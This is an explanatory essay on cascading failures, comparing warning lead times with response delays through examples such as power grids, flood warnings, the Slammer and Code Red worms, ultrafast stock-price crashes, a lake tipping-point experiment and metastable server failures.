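# Warning lead time, cascade speed and response delay

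## What has to happen between a warning and a rescue?

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each part that fails makes others more likely to fail. When a power line switches off, its current moves to neighbouring lines, and these may overload and switch off in turn until a whole region is dark. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) lists epidemics, computer viruses, traffic congestion, broken supply chains and financial crises as examples of the same process. Cascades can take anywhere from seconds to years. People who want to stop one usually depend on a warning, which helps only if it leaves them enough time to respond as planned.

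A forest at the end of a dry summer is fragile, meaning that a disturbance it would normally absorb can start a cascade. A spark from a campfire is the trigger, the event that starts the cascade. The same spark would go out in a wet spring, but in August it lights one tree, whose heat dries and lights the next, and the fire grows until it runs out of fuel or somebody stops it. A ranger can measure how dry the wood is each week but cannot predict when a camper will be careless.

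Power-grid engineers make the same division. The survey *Interaction Graphs for Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grids* (2019) defines a cascading failure as a sequence of dependent outages set off by a few initial disturbances. The disturbance may be a storm, a branch touching a line, a human error or a software fault. What follows depends partly on existing conditions, such as how heavily loaded each component was. In *Small disturbances can trigger cascading failures in power grids*, Huang, Lu and Zhang (2019) modelled networks that were already unstable and found that small disturbances could bring them down. In their simulation of the Spanish grid, such failures were rare, but they spread fast and did great damage.

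The *Financial Stability Report* (2026) from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calls the two ingredients "shocks" and "vulnerabilities". The bank regards shocks as inherently hard to predict, but its staff can track vulnerabilities, such as heavy borrowing or funding that investors can withdraw at short notice, as they build up or recede. It therefore directs most of its monitoring at vulnerabilities.

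### Two kinds of warning

A fragility warning signals that a system has become fragile and comes before any trigger, like a fire-danger sign at the edge of a forest. An onset alarm signals that a cascade has already begun, like a call from a lookout who has seen smoke.

Fragility warnings and onset alarms differ in how much time they leave. Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment after which a response can no longer prevent the harm. A fragility warning may have a lead time of months, because a forest can stay dry all summer before a fire starts. An onset alarm can never have a lead time longer than the cascade. If a fire needs forty minutes to reach a village, an alarm at the first flame leaves forty minutes at most, and a lookout who notices the smoke after ten leaves thirty. The lead time is often shorter still, because the local crew may be unable to stop the fire once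 its front is a kilometre wide, even if the village is still standing. Even before that point, the fire gets harder to put out with every minute of delay.

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed methods for anticipating abrupt changes in ecosystems. They observed that managers may need to predict such a change to avoid it, or may only need to recognise it while it is happening, depending on how quickly they can respond and how quickly the ecosystem changes.

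A warning method's lead time also varies with how fast the system is changing. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers raised a voltage at different speeds until an oscillation in their apparatus suddenly grew large. They recorded how long before the jump two statistical indicators gave warning. The warning time was roughly inversely proportional to the rate of change raised to the power of 0.76 for one indicator and 0.84 for the other, so raising the voltage ten times as fast left only about a sixth or a seventh of the time. An engineer who has measured an indicator's lead time during a slow decline cannot count on the same lead time in a fast one.

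### The four parts of a response

Response latency, written L, is the time from a signal to the moment the response takes effect. It has four parts:

- Detection: a person or a device notices the signal and recognises what it means.
- Decision: somebody chooses a response and, where necessary, gets permission for it.
- Action: people or machines carry the response out, which can include travelling and fetching equipment.
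- Effect: the system takes time to change after the action is complete, as burning wood takes time to cool under water.

A response can prevent the harm only if

lead time > detection + decision + action + effect.

In the forest, the lookout's call leaves thirty minutes to save the village. Suppose the dispatcher takes two minutes to locate the smoke on a map and three to choose a crew. The crew takes seventeen minutes to drive there and lay hoses, and then five to contain the fire with water. The total is twenty-seven minutes, which leaves three to spare. If a locked gate delays the crew by four minutes, the village is lost, even though the alarm was correct and everyone did what they should.

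Flood forecasters do the same subtraction. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540*, a technical letter, defines actual warning time as the maximum potential warning time minus the time people take to recognise the threat and react to it. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004), in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*, list the steps that take up this time: collecting data, identifying the threat, notifying emergency staff and the public, and deciding what to do. In their analysis, a warning system helps by shortening these steps, which gives people more time to act before the water arrives. According to the Corps, forecasters who automate threat recognition can either pass the extra time on to those who must respond or use it to gather information for a better forecast, and the choice is often a judgement call.

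The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the timing condition to fires in nuclear plants, where the safety plan may rely on workers operating valves and other equipment by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide for its reviewers from 2007, uses a timeline. T0 is the first indication of fire. By T1 the staff have confirmed the fire and located it. By T2 they have fetched their tools, reached the equipment, operated it and checked that it responded. T3 is the end of the time available for bringing the plant safely to shutdown. The condition is

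T2 + time margin ≤ T3.

The margin is there because a rehearsal leaves out much of what slows people down in a real fire. A door may be locked or a valve wheel stiff, smoke may force workers into breathing apparatus, and some crews are quicker than others. The NRC therefore distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew beats the deadline once in three attempts, the action is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can do it dependably under varying conditions. In one example, a crew takes less than 15 minutes in the demonstration, and the analysts check that the plant would still escape damage if the work took 30. L in the timing condition should therefore be the latency under difficult conditions.

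Sometimes no operator can meet the condition. The American Nuclear Society standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), since replaced by a 2019 edition, gave designers time criteria for deciding whether they could leave a safety action to an operator or had to make it automatic.

### A cascade that lasts thirty seconds

In a hypothetical power network, a cascade blacks out a city within 30 seconds of starting. Three responses are possible. A relay, a device that cuts a circuit when the current passes a set limit, can isolate the failing part in 0.1 seconds. An operator in the control room can reroute power in 5 minutes, counting all four parts of the latency. A regulator can make the network's owner keep more capacity in reserve, which takes 6 months from the first proposal to the first spare line.

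The onset alarm in this network is as good as an alarm can be, and sounds at the very instant the cascade begins.

| Response | Latency | Onset alarm (at most 30 seconds) | Fragility warning 2 months before the trigger | Fragility warning 12 months before the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.1 second | in time | people can install or reset it | people can install or reset it |
| Operator | 5 minutes | too late | in time | in time |
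| Rule change | 6 months | too late | too late | in time |

The relay would still succeed if the point of no return came one second into the cascade. The operator finishes four and a half minutes after the lights have gone out. Better training and clearer screens might halve the operator's time to 150 seconds, which is still five times too long. The regulator is too slow by a factor of about half a million, which no procedural reform will overcome.

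A fragility warning makes the operator useful again, because five minutes is ample for taking load off the weakest lines if the trigger is still weeks away. The warning also matters for the relay. During the cascade the relay reacts to a current in a tenth of a second and needs no advance notice, but somebody has to install it and choose its limit before the trigger comes, and that work may take days or months.

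The two columns for the fragility warning give the date of the trigger, which nobody in the control room would know in advance. People learn the lead time of a fragility warning only afterwards, so a regulator who starts drafting on the day of the warning cannot tell which column applies.

### What a warning is worth

The harm a warning can prevent depends on the fastest useful response available, not just on the warning's accuracy. Suppose the alarm in the invented network detects eight cascades out of ten and only the operator responds to it. The city goes dark all ten times, and it would still do so if engineers perfected the alarm. If they instead connected the existing alarm to a relay that works, the city would escape eight of the ten blackouts. A relay's speed doesn't help, however, if cutting one line in a tenth of a second overloads the next.

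The rule that flood economists use for acting on a forecast leads to the same conclusion. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, write C for the cost of responding, La for the losses that a response avoids, Lu for the losses that happen anyway, and P for the forecast probability of a flood. Responding costs C + P × Lu on average. Doing nothing costs P × (La + Lu). Responding is the cheaper course when

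P > C / La.

A response that arrives too late avoids no damage. As La shrinks towards zero, the ratio on the right rises past 1, which no probability can exceed, so even a certain forecast gives no reason to pay for the response. La can also fall short for reasons other than lateness. Verkade and Werner estimate it by multiplying the greatest damage a fully effective warning system could avoid by four fractions: the probability that the forecast comes in time, the share of residents who are available to respond, the share who do respond, and the share who respond effectively. With the target values set by Britain's Environment Agency, about half of the avoidable damage is avoided.

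*Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) summarises a study in which Biggs, Carpenter and Brock used a model of a fishery close to an abrupt, lasting change to test how much the speed of the response matters. When fishing drove the change, managers could cut fishing quickly and still avert the change after it had begun. When they could alter the driver only gradually, as in restoring shoreline habitat, they had to start long before the change began. The warning indicators rose strongly only once the change was under way, which was early enough for managers who could cut fishing at once but usually too late for those who had to restore a shoreline. The usefulness of the same indicators therefore depended on how quickly managers could act, although real fisheries may allow more or less time than the model did.

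Once a response is fast enough, accuracy matters again, and there can be a trade-off between accuracy and lead time. In their case study, Verkade and Werner found that warning earlier did not always reduce flood risk. The best time to warn depended on how uncertain the forecast was and on the ratio of cost to avoidable loss, because false alarms also cost money.

A warning can also fail when there is plenty of time to act. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) examined temperature records from honey bee hives for critical slowing down. Systems that show it recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. The researchers found such trends, but the trends distinguished poorly between colonies that later collapsed and those that survived, so a beekeeper who acted on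 them would often have treated the wrong hive.

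## How fast do cascades run, and what does delay cost?

Lateness is often a matter of degree, although the timing condition only separates responses that arrive in time from those that do not. Responders who miss the first minute of a cascade can still save whatever it has not reached. The additional damage from each further second of delay depends on how fast the cascade is growing.

### The price of a minute

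Many cascades grow exponentially at first, because each failed part causes new failures at a steady average rate. Suppose that N₀ parts have failed when the alarm sounds. If the growth rate is g, the number of failed parts after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt).

If a response has latency L, the damage when it takes effect is e^(gL) times what it was at the alarm. Damage doubles every 0.693/g, so a latency of ten doubling times multiplies it by 1,024. Halving the latency to five doubling times reduces the multiplier to 32, because L is in the exponent.

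Growth slows when the cascade runs short of things to reach. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, use an equation from epidemiology to describe this for computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anybody's help. If i is the share of vulnerable computers that already have the worm, then

di/dt = g × i × (1 − i).

While i is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the growth is exponential. As i rises, more of the worm's attempts reach computers that already have it. New infections come fastest when half of the vulnerable computers have the worm. Near the end, further delay makes almost no difference because almost all the vulnerable computers are already infected.

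### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated its growth from the probes that reached monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that rate, a minute's delay allowed about seven doublings and multiplied infections by about 133, or by 80 to 256 within the measurement error. Code Red, a worm of July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes, so a minute's delay added about 2 per cent.

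Moore and colleagues also estimated that each infected computer initially infected 7 others a minute, which doesn't quite fit a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Under continuous exponential growth, 7 a minute would mean a doubling every 5.9 seconds, while 8.5 seconds corresponds to 4.9 a minute. Early on, an infected computer sent about 4,000 probes a second to random addresses, and at least 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers. Those numbers give a doubling time of about 9.9 seconds, or less if more computers were vulnerable, so 8.5 seconds looks like the sounder figure.

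The Slammer worm spread quickly because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected computer could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried, then wait until a reply came or the attempt timed out. After about three minutes Slammer was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and its growth slowed because many networks had no capacity left. Within ten minutes it had infected over 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers.

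Suppose that an alarm had sounded when 100 of 75,000 vulnerable computers had the worm, and that some response could then have stopped the spread completely. Leaving the congestion aside, the equation above gives these losses:

| Latency of the response | Computers infected when it takes effect |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 230 |
| 1 minute | about 11,000 |
| 2 minutes | about 72,000 |
| 1 hour | all 75,000 |

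Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, which was quick by human standards. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a port that few critical services needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the filters relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. Filtering within fifteen minutes would have prevented hardly more infections than filtering within an hour. The useful response was to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, which was released in July 2002, and people could have done this at any time in the six months before the worm arrived.

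### Correcting on old information

The table assumes a response that acts once and stops everything. Many responses are continuous instead: somebody measures the size of the problem and pushes back in proportion. Engineers call this proportional feedback, and delay can make it fail altogether. Let y be the size of the disturbance, and let the correction at each moment be k times the value of y a time L earlier. Then

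dy/dt = g × y(t) − k × y(t − L).

Without a delay, any k larger than g makes the disturbance shrink. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that once L reaches 1/g, no value of k works. Plain proportional correction can therefore succeed only if

gL < 1.

Someone balancing a broom while watching it on a delayed video would run into this limit. A gentle push comes too late, because the broom is already leaning further than the video shows. A hard push goes on too long, because the video still shows a lean after the broom has passed upright, and the broom falls the other way. If the delay is short, a push of intermediate strength will work. As the delay approaches 1/g, the range of workable strengths shrinks to nothing.

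We can derive the limit by starting with k larger than g, so that the system is stable without delay, and increasing L. At the border of instability, the disturbance oscillates at some frequency ω without growing or shrinking. This oscillation satisfies the equation only if g = k cos(ωL) and ω = k sin(ωL). Dividing the second condition by the first gives tan(ωL) = ω/g. The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle, so ω/g is larger than ωL, and L is smaller than 1/g. The system therefore reaches the border of instability before the delay reaches 1/g, whatever the choice of k.

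Pushing harder (a larger k) lowers the limit on the delay L. The limit is just under 1/g when k is barely above g, 0.60/g at k = 2g, and 0.15/g at k = 10g.

For Slammer, 1/g (where g is the growth rate) is about 12 seconds. A team that tracked the infection and countered it in proportion to its size would have had that long to detect a change, decide, act and have the action take effect, or about 7 seconds if the strength of its response, k, were twice g. For Code Red, 1/g is 53 minutes.

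Twelve seconds is only a benchmark because the model is simplified. It lets y go negative, as a broom can fall either way, but the number of infected computers cannot drop below zero. An overshoot that would topple a broom might therefore eliminate a worm, though it might also cut off healthy computers. The model ignores saturation too, and it puts no limit on the strength of a correction.

Better controllers can also tolerate more delay. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, cite an earlier result for systems with a single growing disturbance of this kind. If one fixed linear controller must handle every delay from zero up to some maximum, and can use the full measurement history, that maximum cannot exceed 2/g. For Slammer, that would be about 25 seconds, far less than the minutes a person needs.

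A controller that knows the delay can do better still by acting on a forecast. In the method Kunisch and Rodrigues develop, the controller uses the available measurements to calculate what the state will be when the correction arrives, and corrects for that. The forecast has to be accurate, however. With a one-minute delay, a forecaster who knew Slammer's doubling time only to within a second would have had to multiply the current number of infections by somewhere between 80 and 256, and could have been wrong by a factor of three.

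### How fast and how widely defenders must act

A block that stops all of a worm's traffic at once isn't subject to the feedback limit, because it doesn't have to be matched to the size of the outbreak. It still has to start early and cover enough of the network. Moore, Shannon and colleagues ran simulations to find out how early and how much. They studied containment because repair was slow. After Code Red, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most infected computers.

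The simulated internet had 360,000 vulnerable computers. Each infected one sent 10 probes a second to random addresses, and the researchers counted the infections after 24 hours. Their reaction time included detecting the worm, telling every participant and activating the block, so it is close to the latency L. They compared blacklisting with content filtering. Blacklisting blocks each infected computer by its address, so defenders must identify each one separately. Content filtering blocks any packet that carries the worm's signature, so defenders only need to identify the worm once to block every copy, as long as it doesn't change form.

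In the ideal case, where every computer took part, blacklisting held the simulated worm to 1 per cent of the vulnerable computers if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same result with a reaction time of up to 2 hours. These limits are somewhat stricter than Code Red itself would require, because the simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes instead of every 37.

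The 20 minutes for blacklisting equal 1/g for the simulated worm. While most computers are still uninfected, a computer that stays connected for a time R after its infection passes the worm to g × R others on average. If g × R is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The feedback limit has the same threshold but a different mechanism.

Filtering allows a longer delay because the worm grows for only one period before the block stops every copy. Two hours is six times 1/g, so each computer infected at the start leads to about e⁶, or 400, infections. One per cent of the vulnerable population is 3,600.

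Faster worms leave less time for either blacklisting or filtering. To hold the infection to 10 per cent at 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to begin within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. By the formula in *Internet Quarantine*, infections by that faster worm double every 8.3 seconds, so it is a fair stand-in for Slammer. Two minutes is ten times the 12-second feedback limit, but it assumes a filter on every computer in the world and instant notice of the first infection.

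A response planned for the average outbreak can also be inadequate. Four hours into the simulated outbreak, the worm had reached 55 per cent of the vulnerable computers on average, but defenders who wanted to be prepared for 95 outbreaks out of 100 had to plan for 80 per cent. In the worst of these outbreaks, a few chance infections early on had the same effect as starting 24 minutes sooner.

The researchers then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part. They mapped the routes between vulnerable computers across more than 6,000 separately run networks and placed filters on only some of those networks. A reaction time of 2 hours had been enough in the ideal case. With the same delay, the slower worm infected over a quarter of the vulnerable computers when three-quarters of the networks filtered traffic where their customers connect. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept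 infections below 5 per cent, because so much traffic between other networks passes through them.

When the worm sent 100 probes a second, a fast response no longer made up for gaps in filtering. Even with filters at the 100 largest providers, which covered about 99 per cent of the routes, and a reaction time of less than a second, the worm still reached at least 18 per cent of its targets through the few open routes. The exact figures apply to the internet of 2001 and to worms that choose addresses at random, but they show why a very small L does not guarantee containment.

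### Price swings faster than a person

Share prices can move faster than the Slammer worm spread. Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and co-authors searched price records from January 2006 to February 2011 for what they called ultrafast extreme events. According to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), they defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up, and falling by at least 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. A spike is the same pattern in the upward direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, which works out at about 14 per trading day across the market. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* incorrectly gives the rate as almost one per trading day.

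The university's announcement, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), reports that the number of these events rose steeply as their duration fell below human reaction time, which it gives as about a second for someone facing danger. Johnson's team concluded that at this timescale the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. Johnson argued that very fast trading programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from and tend to crowd into the same one. He ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as the cause.

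If that is right, the events are cascades, in which one program's sale triggers the next. But the count alone can't show that they are cascades, because a price move that lasts half a second certainly involves machines but may come from a single order.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had examined individual trades in 5,140 such events from four turbulent months in 2008 and 2010. They blamed the rules that Johnson's team dismissed. An exchange keeps a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, with the best prices at the top. US regulations required traders to respect the best price on every exchange, but not the next-best ones further down. A trader could use an intermarket sweep order, which takes the best offers everywhere and then works down the list on one exchange, even if better prices remain on others. Golub and colleagues traced 68 per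 cent of the events to these orders, and another 5 per cent to exchanges that routed ordinary orders similarly. They could not classify the remaining 27.5 per cent.

In one of their examples, from 7 October 2008, 58 trades pushed Goldman Sachs shares down by 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds. All but the first were marked as sweep orders. Such a burst can occur without any program reacting to another.

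Like Johnson, Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within milliseconds, because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. The two explanations differ on whether these programs set one another off. The order marks are evidence against Johnson's explanation for many events, but they leave more than a quarter of the events unexplained, and the sample covers only the months with the most crashes.

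Later evidence also points away from a chain of machine reactions. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a mostly overlapping set of 100 in 2021. The largest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. They think that traders, human or machine, cancel waiting offers and leave gaps between the remaining prices, so the next order makes the price jump. They lacked the full record of offers and do not exclude other mechanisms. Their group's earlier work had traced 60 per cent of the events in 2007 and 2008 to single large orders.

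Whichever account is right, no person could have stepped in during any of these events, and often nobody needed to. The Goldman Sachs price returned to its earlier level at once, but Henrichs and colleagues found that only a few prices recovered after one trade and that most stayed near the extreme for the next 50 to 100 trades. The events also raised costs for anyone who had to trade just afterwards. In the sample of Golub and colleagues, the average gap between the best buying and selling prices rose from 0.24 per cent in the minute before an event to 0.58 per cent in the minute after.

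Occasionally the damage was permanent. When the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and the shares were off the market by the end of the day. The average event in the sample was over even sooner, but a price that recovers by itself needs no intervention, unlike an infected computer, which stays infected until somebody cleans it.

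### From milliseconds to hours

The first three rows below give the length of a price move, while the last two give the time a worm took to reach most or all of its victims. The first two rows may describe single orders, not cascades in the strict sense. Code Red left hours to respond, but an operator who needs five minutes, like the one in the invented power network, would have been too late for all three price falls and for most of Slammer's victims.

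| Event | What happened | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ultrafast price event, 2008 and 2010 | a share price moved by about 2.5 per cent | 0.4 seconds | Golub and colleagues |
| First trading of BATS shares, 2012 | the price fell to almost nothing | 1.5 seconds | Golub and colleagues |
| Flash crash of 6 May 2010 | a leading US share index lost 900 points | under 5 minutes | Golub and colleagues |
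| Slammer, 2003 | the worm infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable computers | 10 minutes | Moore, Paxson and colleagues |
| Code Red, 2001 | the worm infected almost 360,000 computers | 14 hours | Moore, Shannon and colleagues |

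## What can be measured before a cascade starts?

Most of the cascades described so far moved too fast for anyone who waited for an onset alarm to respond in time, but the conditions behind them had often existed for much longer. On any day in the six months before Slammer, for example, a network administrator could have counted the computers that still lacked Microsoft's patch.

Statisticians can infer how fragile a system is from how slowly it recovers from small everyday disturbances. This requires a long record of the system's behavior but little knowledge of how it works. People who know how a system fails can measure its safety margin directly, such as a server's spare capacity or a bank's capital.

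### Slow recovery

Let x be a system's distance from its point of balance. A restoring force pulls x back at the recovery rate λ, while random disturbances of strength σ keep pushing it away:

dx/dt = −λx + σξ(t).

Here ξ(t) is noise whose value at one moment is independent of its value at the next. This simple equation suits many systems because, close to a stable equilibrium, the restoring force is approximately linear, whatever its full form (*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points*, 2025).

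Without noise, a deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the recovery rate. Critical slowing down is a fall in λ towards zero. Observers can detect it without deliberately disturbing the system, because noise already disturbs it.

Two formulas follow. In a short time dt, the restoring force removes 2λV dt from the variance V, and the noise adds σ² dt. The variance settles where the two are equal, so

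variance = σ² / 2λ.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between one measurement and the next, taken a time Δ later. On average, a share e^(−λΔ) of the first deviation is left by then, and the noise that arrives in between has nothing to do with it. Hence

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔ).

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per hour, the time a deviation takes to halve grows from 42 minutes to about seven hours. The variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation of hourly measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

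Variance alone can mislead, because disturbances 3.2 times as strong would also raise it tenfold without any change in recovery. The autocorrelation formula doesn't contain the disturbance strength σ, so it helps to check both. Sampling too rarely or too often can make a rise in autocorrelation easy to miss. In this example, it would rise only from zero to 0.09 with daily measurements, and from 0.983 to 0.998 with measurements every minute.

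Measuring the variance also takes longer as the system becomes more fragile. For a continuous record of length T, the typical error in the estimated variance is about √(2/(λT)) of the true value, so reducing the error to 20 per cent requires a record of length 50/λ.

| Recovery rate λ, per hour | Variance | Hourly autocorrelation | Record needed for a 20 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 | 2 days |
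| 0.5 | 1σ² | 0.61 | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 2.5σ² | 0.82 | 10 days |
| 0.1 | 5σ² | 0.90 | 3 weeks |

A shorter record would show a tenfold rise but not a modest one. Researchers usually calculate the indicators over a moving window, such as the latest 28 days, and look for a trend. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) explains that this works only if conditions hardly change within one window. This requirement is harder to meet near the tipping point, where recovery is slowest, which is one reason an estimated date for the tipping point is less reliable than the finding that a trend exists.

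Large natural systems can require very long observation windows. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) calculates these windows for a model of this major system of Atlantic currents. At one stage of the model's decline, detecting a rise in autocorrelation with 95 per cent confidence requires about 75 years of data, and detecting a rise in variance requires a shorter record. As in the voltage experiment, a faster decline leaves less warning time.

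### The lake experiment

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the theory by pushing a whole lake over a tipping point. At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, and it held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on them. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in two batches in June and July 2009. For reference, they used a nearby lake that had the same weather but was already dominated by adult bass, so a change in the first lake alone would point to the added fish.

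Seekell (2016), in *Passing the point of no return*, describes the feedback the team wanted to trigger. Sunfish compete with young bass, and few young bass reach adulthood while sunfish are plentiful. Once there are enough adult bass to keep sunfish numbers low, more young bass survive and the bass population grows without further help. By late August 2009, the lake held almost 1,300 young bass.

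The team looked for the warning in algae rather than in fish. The algae respond to the tiny animals that graze on them, and those animals respond to the fish. Over three summers, floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment of algae, every five minutes. Each day, the researchers calculated most of their indicators from the previous 28 days of daily chlorophyll values.

One indicator, the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, rose in late 2008. Variance was high for most of 2009 and in early 2010. From about the end of June 2009, autocorrelation stayed near one for five weeks, and the estimated recovery rate was close to zero for most of that time. Both signals reappeared in 2010 and lasted until late July. By about 18 August 2010, roughly 13.5 months after autocorrelation first came close to one, the lake resembled the reference lake in its small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

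Those months run to the end of the transition, so they may overstate the lead time. The lake passed its tipping point in the third year, and Seekell, who took part in the experiment, puts the first warnings up to a year and a half before that. Nobody tried to reverse the shift after the warning, so neither figure is a proven lead time.

No warning signs appeared in the reference lake. Few managers have such a lake for comparison, so Seekell favours a test with a built-in threshold for a warning. The test, which economists often use, detects variability that comes in clusters. It was the most powerful indicator the team tried.

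Carpenter and colleagues point out that they designed the experiment to give the signals the best possible chance. They added the predators slowly relative to how fast plankton respond, and they sampled far more often than most monitoring programmes do. The result is strong evidence that the signals can precede a real shift in a whole ecosystem, but weaker evidence that a lake authority with ordinary records would see them. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached the sceptical conclusion stated in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

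### Signals that stay flat or fall

Some systems approach a tipping point without a rise in autocorrelation. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* includes a proof of this for systems that swing back and forth as they recover. If a full swing takes four measurements, the correlation between one measurement and the next stays at zero right up to the tipping point. The variance still grows without limit, so an observer who tracks both indicators would notice the rise in variance.

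The choice of variable can matter as much. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a model of an object that moves with friction. Near the tipping point, the autocorrelation of the object's position rises faster than in the simpler model without a separate velocity, but the autocorrelation of its velocity settles at a value that depends on the friction and shows no slowing down. A position sensor and a velocity sensor on the same system could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is close to tipping.

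Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a transition. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews models in which they fall because recovery speeds up. Recovery can speed up when a slow change narrows the range of states from which the system can recover. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a prey population that fluctuates chaotically. As predators take more of the prey, the population's variance declines, and then the population dies out. They also cite a simulated food chain in which the top predator disappears without any change in the variance or skew of any population. Noise or rapid change can also tip a system that has shown no slowing in its recovery.

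False positives also occur, because the same signals can precede gradual, harmless transitions. Anyone who relies on the signals therefore needs to know what kind of tipping point to expect. This makes the method less appealing, since it was supposed to work without a model.

### Measuring the margin itself

Measuring a safety margin directly does not require a long record. An accountant can calculate from one balance sheet how far a bank's assets can fall before it becomes insolvent. A bank that has $100 million in assets and owes $95 million is insolvent once the assets lose more than 5 per cent of their value. If it owed $80 million, they would have to lose more than 20 per cent.

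It is less obvious which margin to measure when a feedback loop could start. Suppose that a server can answer 100 requests a second, in order of arrival, and that users send 60 new ones a second. If no answer arrives within two seconds, their software resends the request, up to twice. The server cannot detect when a sender has stopped waiting, so it processes the outdated copies too. On an ordinary day every answer arrives within two seconds, so there are no retries and the server is idle 40 per cent of the time.

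When new requests jump to 150 a second, the queue grows by 50 every second. If the surge ends after three seconds, 150 requests are waiting. The last of them gets its answer within 1.5 seconds, and the server clears the backlog in about four seconds.

If the surge lasts ten seconds, the queue passes 200 requests after four seconds. After that, each new request waits more than two seconds, so its answer arrives after the sender has stopped waiting. When the surge ends, users again send 60 new requests a second, but each one now leads to three attempts. The server receives 180 attempts a second and can answer only 100, so the queue keeps growing. Each minute before somebody switches off the retries adds 4,800 requests to the queue and two minutes to the time it takes to clear.

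The number of retries determines how much load the server can carry and still recover from any surge:

| Retries allowed | Attempts per second after the surge, if all time out | Load below which the server always recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 per second |
| 1 | 120 | 50 per second |
| 2 | 180 | 33 per second |
| 4 | 300 | 20 per second |

On an ordinary day, a gauge of spare capacity shows 40 per cent in every row of the table. The server does have that margin when there are no retries, but with two retries it is already carrying almost twice its safe load.

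### Failures that outlast their trigger

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases where a temporary trigger pushes a service into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. They noted that nothing in a service's past points to such failures, which are far easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

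In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. Engineers ended most of the failures by shedding load, and fixing the original fault was often not enough.

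Their formula generalises the last column of the table. A service is stable, meaning that it recovers from any trigger once the trigger is gone, if

normal load < normal capacity / maximum amplification.

Amplification is the factor by which the feedback can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. Allowing two retries gives a factor of three, because each request can be sent three times. If the software retries without limit, no load is safe. Above the highest safe load, the service is vulnerable, but operators often choose to run it there because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that handles 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, deals with nine out of ten. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

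Vulnerability also varies by degree, as the team showed with a replicated database. Clients sent it about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The team then temporarily cut the main server's processing power. The database recovered from a 78 per cent cut lasting ten seconds and from an 80 per cent cut lasting nine seconds. It did not recover from an 80 per cent cut lasting ten seconds, and answered only about 600 requests a second while the clients sent up to 20,000. When the team reduced the load by about 30 per cent beforehand, the database recovered from that cut too.

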